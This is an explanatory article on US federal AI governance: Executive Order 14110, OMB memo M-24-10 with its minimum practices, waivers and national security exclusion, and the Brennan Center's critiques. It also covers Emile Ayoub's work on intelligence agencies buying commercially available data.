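# Emile Ayoub and the US rules on government AI: Executive Order 14110 and OMB memo M-24-10

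## The October 2023 order, the draft agency rules and the first objections

Emile Ayoub is senior counsel in the Liberty and National Security Program of the Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University School of Law. He works on government surveillance and on how technology affects civil rights and civil liberties. The Brennan Center calls itself a nonpartisan law and policy institute, but it also campaigns. On one of its topic pages, *Social Media* (2019), staff write that they expose government monitoring programs and "advocate for better safeguards." From late 2023 the Center pressed the White House over two documents on the federal government's own use of AI. President Biden signed the first, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies and drafts the president's budget,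 issued the second, memo M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Most of the Center's work on the two documents appeared under the names of Ayoub's colleagues.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds the departments and agencies that answer to the president, and it reaches private companies only where an existing statute gives the president power over them. An OMB memo ranks below an order. It is addressed to the heads of agencies, who must follow it as management policy. Neither is a statute passed by Congress, so a new president can revoke an order with a signature, and OMB can withdraw a memo. Someone harmed by an agency that ignores the rules usually cannot sue on the basis of them. Biden's order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ends with a standard clause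 under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its agencies. The order also excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

In *Experts React* (2023), a collection of first responses in the online law and security journal Just Security, Paul Barrett of New York University's business school pointed out that a successor could reverse Biden's instructions, and that they lacked the enforcement power of good legislation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

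### What Biden ordered

In Section 10.1, the most relevant part of the order here, Biden gave the director of OMB 150 days to write guidance for agencies. The deadline fell on 28 March 2024, the day the final memo came out. Under the guidance, each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer to promote AI and manage its risks. OMB also had to set minimum practices, which are safeguards that agencies must apply when their use of AI affects people's rights or safety. Biden named several to include "where appropriate": consulting the public, assessing data quality, checking for and reducing discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring systems after deployment, and giving people human consideration and a remedy when AI contributes to a decision against them.

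OMB had to list uses that would count by default as affecting rights or safety. The default matters because an agency has to justify exempting a listed system from the safeguards, but might not notice that they apply to an unlisted one.

The section also encouraged agencies to use AI. Biden discouraged them from broadly banning generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and wanted the larger agencies to pursue high-impact uses of AI.

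President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on trustworthy AI in government, had already set up AI inventories, the published lists in which agencies record their uses of AI. Congress then wrote the inventories into the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so no president could remove them alone. Biden told OMB to issue yearly instructions under that act and to expand what agencies reported about managing risk. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) led a coalition asking the second Trump administration to keep the safeguards, it cited this history, including Trump's own earlier orders. Biden drew the minimum practices from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in 2022, and from a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, neither of which is binding.

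Section 10.1 excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, a statutory term for a government information system used for intelligence, military or similar purposes. In section 4.8, Biden ordered a separate memorandum to cover such AI. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's summary, he directed White House national security officials to draft a document that would guide the use of AI for national security and address adversaries' use of it. The memorandum appeared a year later, in October 2024.

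Section 9 deals with commercially available information, which is data about people that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from data brokers and other firms. Biden told OMB to identify what agencies were buying, especially data that can identify individuals, and to evaluate how they collected, used and shared it. The order again exempted purchases made for national security. The section did little to commit OMB to rules, since the evaluation was only meant to inform "potential guidance." OMB asked for public comment on the subject in October 2024, as Revesz (2024), then head of its regulatory office, announced.

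### The draft memo and its first critics

OMB published a draft of its memo on 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order. Federal Budget IQ counted 196 comments on the draft from companies, associations, interest groups and individuals. The draft included the list of presumed uses, the minimum practices and the role of Chief AI Officer. It also allowed exceptions. A Chief AI Officer could grant a written waiver to skip one or more of the practices for a particular use, and agencies could keep some uses out of their public inventories. The practices did not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

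Supporters liked how much of the Blueprint the draft kept. The Center for American Progress (2023), a policy institute, wrote that the draft put the Blueprint's principles into effect for the government's own AI, within the limits of executive authority.

In Just Security's collection, Faiza Patel, who directs the Brennan Center program where Ayoub works, found the risk practices "fairly robust" and the list of presumed uses extensive, but thought the carve-outs for national security and intelligence left "huge loopholes." She conceded that national security might call for adjustments to the procedures, but argued that the same principles should apply because the public has at least as much interest in safe, effective and non-discriminatory intelligence programs as in any others. She also complained that the exemption's exact scope was unclear. A National Security Council official had pointed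 to a statutory definition at a briefing, but even the systems named there were not a complete list.

In the same collection, Bishop Garrison of George Mason University argued that the White House should have released the national security rules alongside the civilian ones, or before them, with sensitive parts blacked out. Garrison was less sure than Patel about Chief AI Officers, because many agencies already had offices with authority over these programs and a new officer might mostly add bureaucracy and turf disputes.

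Others thought the draft too strict. In an op-ed in *The Hill*, quoted in Notice & Comment's *Artificial Intelligence in Government Services*, Dan Ho and a co-author argued that it would be a "huge blunder" to require public consultation, an appeal mechanism and a right to opt out of AI review for every government service. A big part of government work is categorizing people and things, so a rule that broad would cover a lot of routine work. If the rules cover too much, agencies will need exceptions, and exceptions written for harmless systems may also exempt harmful ones, which is the concern behind the loopholes objection.

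### The Brennan Center's comments of 5 December 2023

The Brennan Center (2023) gave its fullest early statement of its position in a response to OMB, signed by Patel. It praised the draft and made six sets of recommendations.

The first was to end the wholesale exemption for intelligence agencies and national security systems. The Center argued that the Advancing American AI Act excused the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department only from publishing inventories. OMB had also excused the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, and it had exempted national security systems, which the act does not mention. The Center also argued that the exemption would affect people inside the United States. A national security system includes any information system whose use involves intelligence activities, and the intelligence community includes the FBI and parts of the Department of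 Homeland Security, which work largely within the country. The FBI uses facial recognition for both criminal investigations and intelligence. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, had criticised the FBI's accuracy testing and found that 95 percent of its agents using outside facial recognition services had no training. An intelligence office in Homeland Security had compiled dossiers on people protesting in 2020. The Center wanted safeguards, testing and oversight for such programs comparable to those for the rest of government.

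OMB could not have granted the request in full without a change to the order, because Biden had excluded national security systems in section 10.1. In addition, the statute counts only the "intelligence elements" of the FBI as part of the intelligence community. The Center acknowledged this in a footnote but replied that the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence treat the whole bureau as a member in practice. That may well be right, but the size of the gap then depended partly on how officials chose to read the definition.

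On inventories, the Center attacked a footnote. OMB had told agencies to report their uses of AI "to the extent practicable" and consistent with rules protecting privacy, sensitive law enforcement information, national security and "other protected information." The Center called these standards too broad and vague, and asked OMB for several changes:

- An agency could not withhold a system that the public already knew about from press reports, released records or testimony to Congress, because there is little left to protect.
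- An agency claiming an exemption would send OMB a detailed rationale, and OMB would publish the number of exemptions by agency every year, so that the decision did not rest with the agency alone.
- Impracticability would excuse silence only in the most exceptional circumstances.
- Unless a specific law or governmentwide rule clearly forbade it, agencies would always disclose that a system exists, what it can do, what it is for and what rules govern it.
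- OMB would strike the exception for sensitive national security information, or at least explain it, since the separate carve-outs seemed to make it redundant.

The fourth of these is the most important, and the Center argues persuasively that a description of a system reveals nothing about a particular suspect or investigation. Local governments had also tested the idea. By December 2020, fourteen required annual reports on the surveillance technology their police acquired and used. The Center also wanted OMB to publish information that agencies would otherwise report only to OMB, such as their lists of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI (the draft's terms for the uses that trigger the safeguards).

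The most technical of the six recommendations concerns training data, the records from which an AI system learns. OMB had asked agencies to check the "quality and appropriateness" of such data. The Center wanted them to judge this by prevailing academic norms rather than by what agencies had used in the past. Its example was PATTERN, an algorithm the Bureau of Prisons uses to predict whether people in federal custody will reoffend. PATTERN mainly predicts re-arrest, which is not the same as reoffending, and the Center blamed the confusion of the two for unwarranted racial disparities in the predictions. Predicting re-conviction or re-imprisonment would be better, but the necessary data are scattered across state courts and police agencies. An agency that judges its data by what is convenient may not notice that it is measuring the wrong thing. The Center accepted that in some cases agencies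 should abandon a use of AI until better data exist.

The Center also asked OMB to put time limits on waivers, review them and publish their scope, because a Chief AI Officer might give in to operational pressure, as internal civil rights offices had before. Finally, it proposed an independent outside body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors counterterrorism programs.

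In January 2024 nine groups, including the Brennan Center, published a joint digest of their requests, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024). It credits each request to the groups that had made it, so readers can see which of the Brennan Center's requests other groups shared.

| Brennan Center request | Other groups credited |
|---|---|
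| Reconsider exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems | ACLU, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Legal Defense Fund |
| Clarify and narrow exemptions from inventories | ACLU, Center for American Progress, Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society, Leadership Conference on Civil & Human Rights, Legal Defense Fund |
| Tighten waivers and oversee them | ACLU, Center for American Progress, Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Legal Defense Fund, Upturn |
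| Report publicly each year on waivers | Center for Democracy & Technology, Leadership Conference, Legal Defense Fund |
| Create an outside oversight body | None |
| Judge training data by academic norms | Absent from the digest |

Each entry combines related demands, so a group listed under waivers may not have wanted every limit in that entry. A missing name doesn't imply disagreement either, because each group wrote mostly about what it knew. Still, the groups clearly shared the complaint that agencies could excuse themselves too easily. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) had a more specific plan for inventories than the Brennan Center. It wanted an agency's inventory to be the central place to report whether a use affects rights or safety and whether that use has a waiver, and to publish any impact assessment.

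### What Ayoub signed

No known article by Ayoub, alone or with others, is devoted to the order or the memo. Patel alone signed the December 2023 comments, which do not mention Ayoub. When OMB issued the final memo, the press release from the Brennan Center (2024) quoted Patel, while Amos Toh, another senior counsel there, discussed the memo with Federal News Network. *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, a longer analysis by the Center's staff in Just Security, is among the articles by Ayoub's colleague Ivey Dyson but not among his.

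Emile Ayoub's author page on Just Security lists four items from 2023 and 2024. One concerns Meta's decision to reinstate Trump's accounts, and two, an article and a podcast, concern schools using AI to comply with book bans. The fourth, *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, is dated 24 May 2024, and Ayoub is its only author. In it he objects to the discretion that intelligence agencies have when they buy personal data. This is similar to his colleagues' objection to the memo, but he is writing about rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the article doesn't give his opinion of OMB's. In February 2024 he also wrote a report with Elizabeth Goitein on how agencies get around warrant requirements by buying data.

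The closest link between Ayoub and the two documents is the Brennan Center's *Joint Comment Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024), which responds to OMB's request under section 9 of the order. Sixteen organisations signed it on 16 December 2024, and Ayoub is the Brennan Center's contact for questions. Most of it concerns data brokers. In one short passage on OMB's AI guidance, the organisations ask that agencies describe the inputs and outputs of their systems in the inventories, so that the public can tell whether purchased data went into those systems.

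## March 2024: what the memo required and how agencies could avoid it

OMB's final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. After that date they had to stop using any AI that did not comply. The draft deadline was 1 August, which many commenters thought too tight, according to OMB's reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB kept the draft's exclusion of intelligence agencies and national security systems.

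### Which uses of AI counted

OMB defined AI as rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; on equal opportunities, such as fair access to housing, credit or work; or on access to critical government services, such as healthcare.

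AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety, including the safety of human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information. This definition was wider than the one for rights-impacting AI because it covered machines that act without anyone making a decision and required only the potential for harm.

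OMB did not define "a principal basis." The "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so an agency could not avoid the minimum practices merely by showing that its staff also considered other evidence. But OMB did not say how much weight an output needed, or how it had to rank against other evidence, to count as a principal basis. OMB also recognised in the memo that AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but did not extend the minimum practices to those uses.

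*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares this test with the one in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. Sorelle Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memo. In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) judged that the memo went further than most US rules on AI, but wanted it to cover more than the systems that met the principal-basis test.

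To make the definitions easier to apply, OMB listed fourteen categories of use it presumed to be safety-impacting and fourteen it presumed to be rights-impacting. The safety list includes controlling the safety-critical functions of a dam. The rights list includes identifying criminal suspects, screening tenants, assessing the risk posed by people who intend to travel to the United States, and detecting fraudulent use of government services.

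A use fell under the presumption if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The definition's "principal basis" test was stricter, so a tool could be on the list and still fall outside the definition. In that case, the agency's Chief AI Officer could declare that the minimum practices did not apply.

Agencies also had to check their unlisted uses against the definitions, since the lists were not exhaustive.

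### The minimum practices

An agency had to complete three steps before using rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. The first was an impact assessment, which set out the AI's purpose and expected benefit, how it might fail and whom it would affect most. The agency had to support the benefit with measurements where it could, and was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to document where the data came from and how well they represented the real world. If it could not get the data after a reasonable effort, it needed a sufficient description from the vendor.

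The agency then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. An agency without access to the vendor's code could query the system and study its answers. Finally, someone who had not worked directly on the system's development had to review the assessment and the test results. OMB called this an independent evaluation, but the reviewer could be the Chief AI Officer or another office in the same agency.

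Once the AI was in use, the agency had to:

- monitor its performance and its effects on rights and safety;
- review its risks at least once a year, and after any significant change, with new testing each time;
- reduce any new risks, and stop using the AI if they remained unacceptable;
- train the operators, including against automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence;
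- identify the decisions that the AI could not make without additional human oversight;
- describe the system in plain language in the AI inventory, and tell the people it was likely to affect that they were dealing with AI.

Agencies had to meet additional requirements for rights-impacting AI. Before using it, an agency had to check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and whether other data could act as a proxy for a protected trait such as race. It had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions. It also had to consult affected communities.

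While using the AI, the agency had to keep monitoring it for discrimination and notify people when it led to a decision against them. The agency also had to offer human review and a possible remedy to anyone who contested the decision, and let people choose a human alternative from the start. OMB qualified several of these duties with phrases such as "where practicable," so an agency had some discretion even without an exception.

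### The ways out

An agency could avoid or delay the minimum practices in several ways. The table separates listed from unlisted uses because OMB asked for much less paperwork on unlisted ones.

| Way out | Who decided | Grounds | Written record | Who was told | Who could overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on an unlisted use | The agency | The use does not meet either definition, for example because the AI is not a principal basis | None specified | OMB and the public, through the inventory, if the use appears there | Nobody named |
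| Finding on a listed use | Chief AI Officer | The same | Risk assessment specific to the system and its context | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary | Nobody named |
| Waiver of one or more practices | Chief AI Officer | Compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations | Written determination and the same kind of risk assessment | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary | Nobody named |
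| Extension of up to one year | OMB | The agency cannot feasibly comply by the deadline | Detailed justification, interim safeguards and a plan to comply | OMB; no public summary required | OMB could refuse |

The Chief AI Officer could not delegate findings on listed uses or waivers. One decision could cover a group of closely related systems if their risks were substantially identical. The officer could revoke a waiver at any time, and had to reassess it if the system or its context changed significantly. Waivers had no expiry date, but the agency had to certify every year that they were still valid. It also had to publish its reasons, unless law or governmentwide policy prevented it.

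Extensions were much more limited than waivers. Agencies had to apply to OMB before 15 October 2024, and an extension lasted at most a year and could not be renewed. An agency could grant itself a waiver with no end date, and nothing in the memo prevented its Chief AI Officer from waiving a practice after OMB had refused an extension.

### A hypothetical fraud-scoring tool

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores every claim from 0 to 100 for likelihood of fraud. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, so the agency must presume the tool is rights-impacting.

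If the agency suspends payment automatically whenever a score passes 90, the score is clearly a principal basis for the suspension. Before using the tool, staff write an impact assessment that compares it with an alternative, such as checking claims at random. They examine the training data, because past findings of fraud partly reflect where investigators chose to look. They test the tool on current claims, compare its error rates across groups, and check whether ZIP codes stand in for race. A colleague who did not help develop the tool then reviews the results.

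An agency using AI to detect fraud doesn't have to consult the people it suspects, but OMB told agencies to consider when to consult civil society groups or academics about such tools. A claimant who loses a payment gets a notice and, where practicable, a human review, but cannot insist on a human decision from the start. OMB did not require agencies to offer that choice when AI is used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

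If the agency used the same scores only to decide which claims its caseworkers examine first, the Chief AI Officer could reason that the caseworker's investigation, rather than the score, is the principal basis for any suspension. The officer would document a risk assessment, report the finding to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The agency would then not have to follow any of the minimum practices, including the checks for discrimination.

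But the score still affects who is investigated, and a caseworker who sees a 95 on a file may trust it too much. One could also argue that opening an investigation itself has a significant effect, and that the score is a principal basis for that action. Both readings fit the memo, and the officer decides which one applies.

Even if the officer accepts that the tool is rights-impacting, they might waive the notice to claimants on the grounds that it would help organised fraudsters avoid detection, and so would unacceptably impede a critical operation. Claimants would keep any right to notice under other laws, because the memo did not override those, but they might not learn that AI was involved.

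If instead a vendor was slow to provide documentation, the agency could have asked OMB for an extension, to 1 December 2025 at the latest. A claimant might be able to appeal the loss of the benefit, but the memo offered no way to appeal the finding, the waiver or the extension.

### The case against agency discretion

In the Brennan Center's statement of 28 March 2024, Patel welcomed the safeguards but objected that agencies had "too much leeway to opt out" of them. Patel wanted exemptions only in "truly exceptional circumstances" and wanted OMB to review and challenge them rigorously. According to the statement, agencies' decisions to opt out were not subject to external review. The ACLU also had a mixed reaction, approving of the broad list of presumed uses but objecting that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement weakened it.

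The objection is strong because the same official could have several conflicting jobs. A Chief AI Officer had to promote AI in the agency, could carry out the independent evaluation of a system, and could then excuse that system from the safeguards. In Just Security, Brennan Center staff warned that such an office could become "a single point of failure." They noted that many of the first Chief AI Officers also held another operational post. A Chief Information Officer, for example, might want to modernise the agency's systems with AI, but as Chief AI Officer would have to ask whether the AI was necessary.

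In an April 2024 article first published in *The Hill*, the Brennan Center described the officers' decisions as "final and not subject to appeal." That description is accurate for the people affected, but "final" is a little too strong because the officers had to revisit their decisions. OMB could also question an agency or rewrite the memo, though it had given itself no procedure for reversing a particular waiver.

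The same article questioned both grounds for a waiver. It doubted that practices meant to reduce risk could increase it. They can, and OMB gave the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for human approval would be dangerous. But OMB had already allowed for this case in the rule on human oversight, and for fraud detection in the rule on human alternatives. Because these rules dealt with the obvious conflicts, there was less need for a general power to waive.

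The other ground, an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," is more worrying, since it lets an agency weigh its own needs against protecting the public. Toh told Federal News Network that the criteria were "highly subjective," and was especially concerned about law enforcement. Toh thought agencies should never be able to waive the impact assessment. In an emergency, they could do a short one first and a fuller one later. This would have added little work for agencies, because a Chief AI Officer already had to complete a risk assessment before granting a waiver.

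### The New York City comparison

Brennan Center staff supported their argument with evidence from New York City. Since July 2023, a city law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers, or just under 5 percent, and notices from 13.

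The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet the test. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. This is close to the fraud-scoring example, and OMB's test is less precise than the city's.

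The figures do not show that 95 percent of the employers broke or evaded the law. Some may not have used a covered tool. Others may not have known about the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have decided against publishing a completed audit because of the legal risk. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. They offered employers' discretion as a possible explanation for the low numbers, but the Brennan Center's staff presented it as the cause in both articles.

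Weak enforcement may also be part of the explanation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the city's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

The comparison works best for unlisted uses of federal AI, where an agency could decide that the AI was not a principal basis without writing a special assessment. It works less well for listed uses. A New York employer could decide the law did not apply and tell no one, but an agency that made such a finding about a listed use had to document it, report it to OMB and normally publish a summary.

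The inventories also gave outsiders a starting point that they lacked in New York. From 2024, OMB required agencies to identify which of their inventoried uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Agencies also had to publish totals for the uses they kept out of the public inventories. Outsiders could therefore often see that a system existed and how the agency had classified it, which would make a bad classification easier to find but would not prevent it.

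### Why OMB kept the discretion

Before OMB finished the memo, some commenters had asked it to set time limits on waivers or abolish them, as it reported in its reply to public comments. It responded with the yearly certification and the public summaries, which it said would improve transparency and oversight. This met part of what the Brennan Center had requested in December 2023, but each agency still decided whether to grant its own waivers.

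OMB allowed flexibility mainly because the risk of AI depends heavily on context. A system that summarises text, for example, needs different testing when an agency uses it on news articles than when it helps review applications for veterans' benefits. For the same reason, OMB thought that no list could cover every use affecting rights or safety, and that it made little sense to classify a use the same way at every agency. It also rejected a single standard for notices because government decisions vary so much.

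Some commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not think it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to particular consequences.

These are good reasons to let agencies adapt the safeguards to each system, but weaker reasons to let an agency make the final decision about its own exemption, because a reviewer could also take the context into account.

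Friedler and Selbst add a practical reason. OMB's one technical office could not oversee the thousands of ways that agencies use AI (they reported more than two thousand in 2024). Agencies also employ specialists whom OMB lacks, such as health professionals who can assess a medical AI system.

Friedler and Selbst also describe Canada's approach, without arguing that it is better. A federal department there fills in a questionnaire that produces a risk score for each system. Senior officials within the department can approve systems at the lower three levels, but a system at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. This approach has its own weakness, because a department can lower a system's total score by offsetting one kind of risk with unrelated safeguards.

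The Canadian system suggests that outside approval is possible if it is limited to the most serious cases. To meet Patel's demand, OMB would have had to review only the waivers and the findings on listed uses, which agencies already had to send it within 30 days. OMB had also agreed to judge extension requests individually. Its lack of specialist knowledge is a harder objection to answer. OMB might not have been able to tell whether a medical system was safe, but it could have checked whether an agency had done a proper risk assessment and whether its reasons met one of the two grounds for a waiver.

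## 2024 to 2026: national security systems and purchased data

Even if OMB had reviewed every waiver, it would have missed much of the government's most sensitive AI, because the memo's minimum practices did not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, or to the intelligence agencies at all. An agency using such AI needed no waiver, so it did not have to record reasons for one or publish a summary.

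### The argument over the exclusion

In its December 2023 comments, the Brennan Center acknowledged that Biden had promised a separate document for national security AI, but objected to leaving so much AI that affects people's rights to "an opaque national security track." Its best evidence concerned systems that serve both intelligence and law enforcement. The FBI had a facial recognition program and contracts with companies such as Dataminr and ZeroFox to monitor social media, and it used these programs for both criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis used an AI tool called Tangles to build detailed profiles of individuals from the web, though the department's own lawyers had found that the office's employees did not adequately understand which speech the law protects. The office was also developing AI tools for the department's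 law enforcement branches, so its systems could end up in ordinary policing.

Under the draft, the Defense Department would report to OMB any uses of AI that were not part of a national security system. The Center also made the more modest request that the intelligence agencies do the same, which would have shown how much of their AI had no national security purpose.

Other commenters worried that an agency could exempt a law enforcement or immigration system by giving it some trivial security function. Some asked how the rules would apply to a system shared by civilian and intelligence agencies. OMB left the exclusion as it was and gave several reasons:

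- Biden had written in section 10.1 that the guidance "shall not apply" to AI used as a component of a national security system.
- Neither the requirements nor the powers in the Advancing American AI Act extended to the intelligence agencies.
- Federal law limits which systems can count as national security systems, and agencies should not make that designation lightly.
- National security systems already had to meet other governance rules and strict cybersecurity controls.

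The first reason is conclusive for national security systems, but the second is weaker. OMB said elsewhere in the same reply that the memo was also based on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and on its long-standing authority over agencies' information technology. It did not explain why these could not cover an intelligence agency's ordinary software, such as a tool for screening job applicants. The cybersecurity controls protect a system from intruders but don't test whether it misidentifies people.

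OMB gave no clear rule for systems that serve both national security and other purposes. Biden's wording, "when it is used as a component," suggests that the exclusion depends on the use, so the same software could be exempt for one use and covered for another. But each agency would have to decide which uses are exempt, and its public AI inventory would omit them.

### Ayoub's article on purchased data

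In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, released its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The framework set new rules for data the agencies buy, which they can analyse with AI. Agencies had until August 2024 to adopt the rules.

The strictest rules apply to "sensitive" data. Purchased data is sensitive if an agency expects it to contain a "substantial volume" of information identifying U.S. persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. A smaller amount is enough if the data concerns matters such as health, religion, finances or political opinions, or if it reveals someone's pattern of life. Before buying sensitive data, an agency must:

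- identify the mission or administrative need, and have its lawyers determine whether the purchase is legal;
- assess the risks to privacy and civil liberties, and whether filtered or anonymised data would be enough;
- make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from, and check its quality;
- assess the security risks;
- decide whether the value of the data probably outweighs the risks that it cannot reasonably reduce.

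The head of the agency, or a senior official acting for them, must approve the purchase and document the analysis. Agencies report their purchases to ODNI every year, and ODNI must publish a report every two years.

In his Just Security article of 24 May 2024, Ayoub argues that the framework's fundamental flaw is that it doesn't stop agencies from buying information they would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to get cell phone location records from a phone company. Agencies interpret the ruling as covering only the type of location record in that case, and only when the government compels a company to provide it. They therefore buy location data from brokers without a warrant.

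Ayoub responds that Congress and the courts have already weighed the sensitivity of such information against the government's need for it, so agencies should not substitute their own balancing test. He expects ODNI to object that private buyers can get the same data. He replies that ODNI has already accepted that government purchases need special rules because they pose special risks to civil liberties.

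This reply shows that the government can be held to a stricter standard than a private buyer, but not that it should need a warrant. Ayoub relies on *Carpenter* for the warrant requirement, but he concedes that the purchases may violate only the spirit of that ruling, which is probably why he wants legislation. He points to the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban police and intelligence agencies from buying certain sensitive data, including location data. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

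Ayoub also objects to the discretion the framework leaves to agencies. Agencies decide what counts as a "substantial volume," and the definition of sensitive data does not explicitly list location data, biometric data or browsing history. ODNI's glossary partly closes this gap, since it treats long-term location data from a phone as identifying information if an agency could match it to a person. As Ayoub notes, ODNI offers its list of extra safeguards, such as limiting who can search the data, only as examples, so an agency must adopt "one or more measures" but can choose which. He warns that the framework could become "a box-checking exercise" because its standards are so subjective and its exceptions so numerous.

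Two of his criticisms are slightly overstated. He writes that agencies can bypass privacy officials and legal counsel for operational security. Agencies can exclude both from the wider discussion of a purchase, but the framework separately requires an agency's lawyers to determine whether the purchase is legal. He also writes that agencies can waive the procedures in exigent circumstances. They can only postpone them, and must record why and complete them promptly afterwards, though by then the agency already has the data.

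Ayoub is more positive about the requirements to document and report purchases. He thinks they could significantly improve transparency, provided agencies don't routinely claim that disclosure is impracticable or would expose intelligence sources.

Ayoub does not mention AI, Biden's order or the memo in the article. His complaints about discretion resemble his colleagues' complaints about the memo, because in both cases agency officials apply vague standards and can set safeguards aside for operational reasons. But a waiver under the memo could last indefinitely, whereas an agency that buys data in an emergency must complete the required procedures afterward. Toh wanted a similar requirement for AI impact assessments. Ayoub's main objection, that agencies are avoiding warrants, has no counterpart in the Center's criticism of the memo.

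### The joint comment to OMB

OMB's October 2024 request for information, issued under section 9 of Biden's order, covered the whole executive branch, including agencies outside ODNI's framework. A joint comment that December from the Brennan Center and fifteen other organisations focused on police and intelligence agencies. Ayoub was a contact for the comment but did not sign it. Its footnotes cite another of his articles, from September 2024 on ODNI's framework, for the warning about box-checking.

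The groups asked OMB to adopt as policy restrictions that Congress had not passed. Police and intelligence agencies would need a warrant, court order or subpoena to buy data if the law would normally require one to obtain it. Other agencies could not buy the data and pass it on to them. The same requirement would apply to searches of data that agencies already held. The groups also wanted OMB to recommend substantial budget cuts for agencies that broke the rules, a penalty similar to those OMB had declined to commit to for the memo.

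They had good evidence that agencies did not always follow existing privacy rules. Homeland Security's inspector general had found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Secret Service all bought phone location data without first getting the legally required privacy assessments approved. One Customs and Border Protection employee had used such data to track coworkers. That agency published its assessment in August 2024, after nearly five years of purchases.

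According to the comment, data brokers sometimes use AI to fill gaps in their records and to infer people's ethnicity, religion or political views. The groups say these inferences are often "junk." An agency can then use its own AI to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, or to infer more about them. Errors in the purchased data can lead to a wrongful arrest or a misdirected investigation. The public usually cannot trace any of this, because agencies reveal little about which AI systems process purchased data or are trained on it. The groups therefore wanted AI inventories to describe each system's inputs and outputs.

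The rules that applied depended on which office was using the data, though neither ODNI's rules for buying data nor the memo's minimum practices for AI required a warrant. Suppose two parts of Homeland Security had bought the same location data in mid-2024 and used AI to find people who had attended several protests. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis is part of the intelligence community, so it would have had to follow ODNI's rules but not the minimum practices. Customs and Border Protection is not, so ODNI's rules would not have applied to it. The minimum practices would have covered its AI from December 2024 if the output was a principal basis for a significant action and the AI was not part of a national security system.

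Trump revoked the order five weeks after the groups submitted their comment, and with it the instruction behind OMB's review.

### NSM-25 and its framework

Biden signed the promised national security memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, accompanied by a framework for AI in national security systems. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

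The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. One of the high-impact uses was identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, so that the military or police could act against them.

The framework therefore filled part of the gap that the Brennan Center had complained about, but it still let Chief AI Officers waive the minimum practices. They could do so on much the same grounds as under the memo, or if following the practices would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. Agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses.

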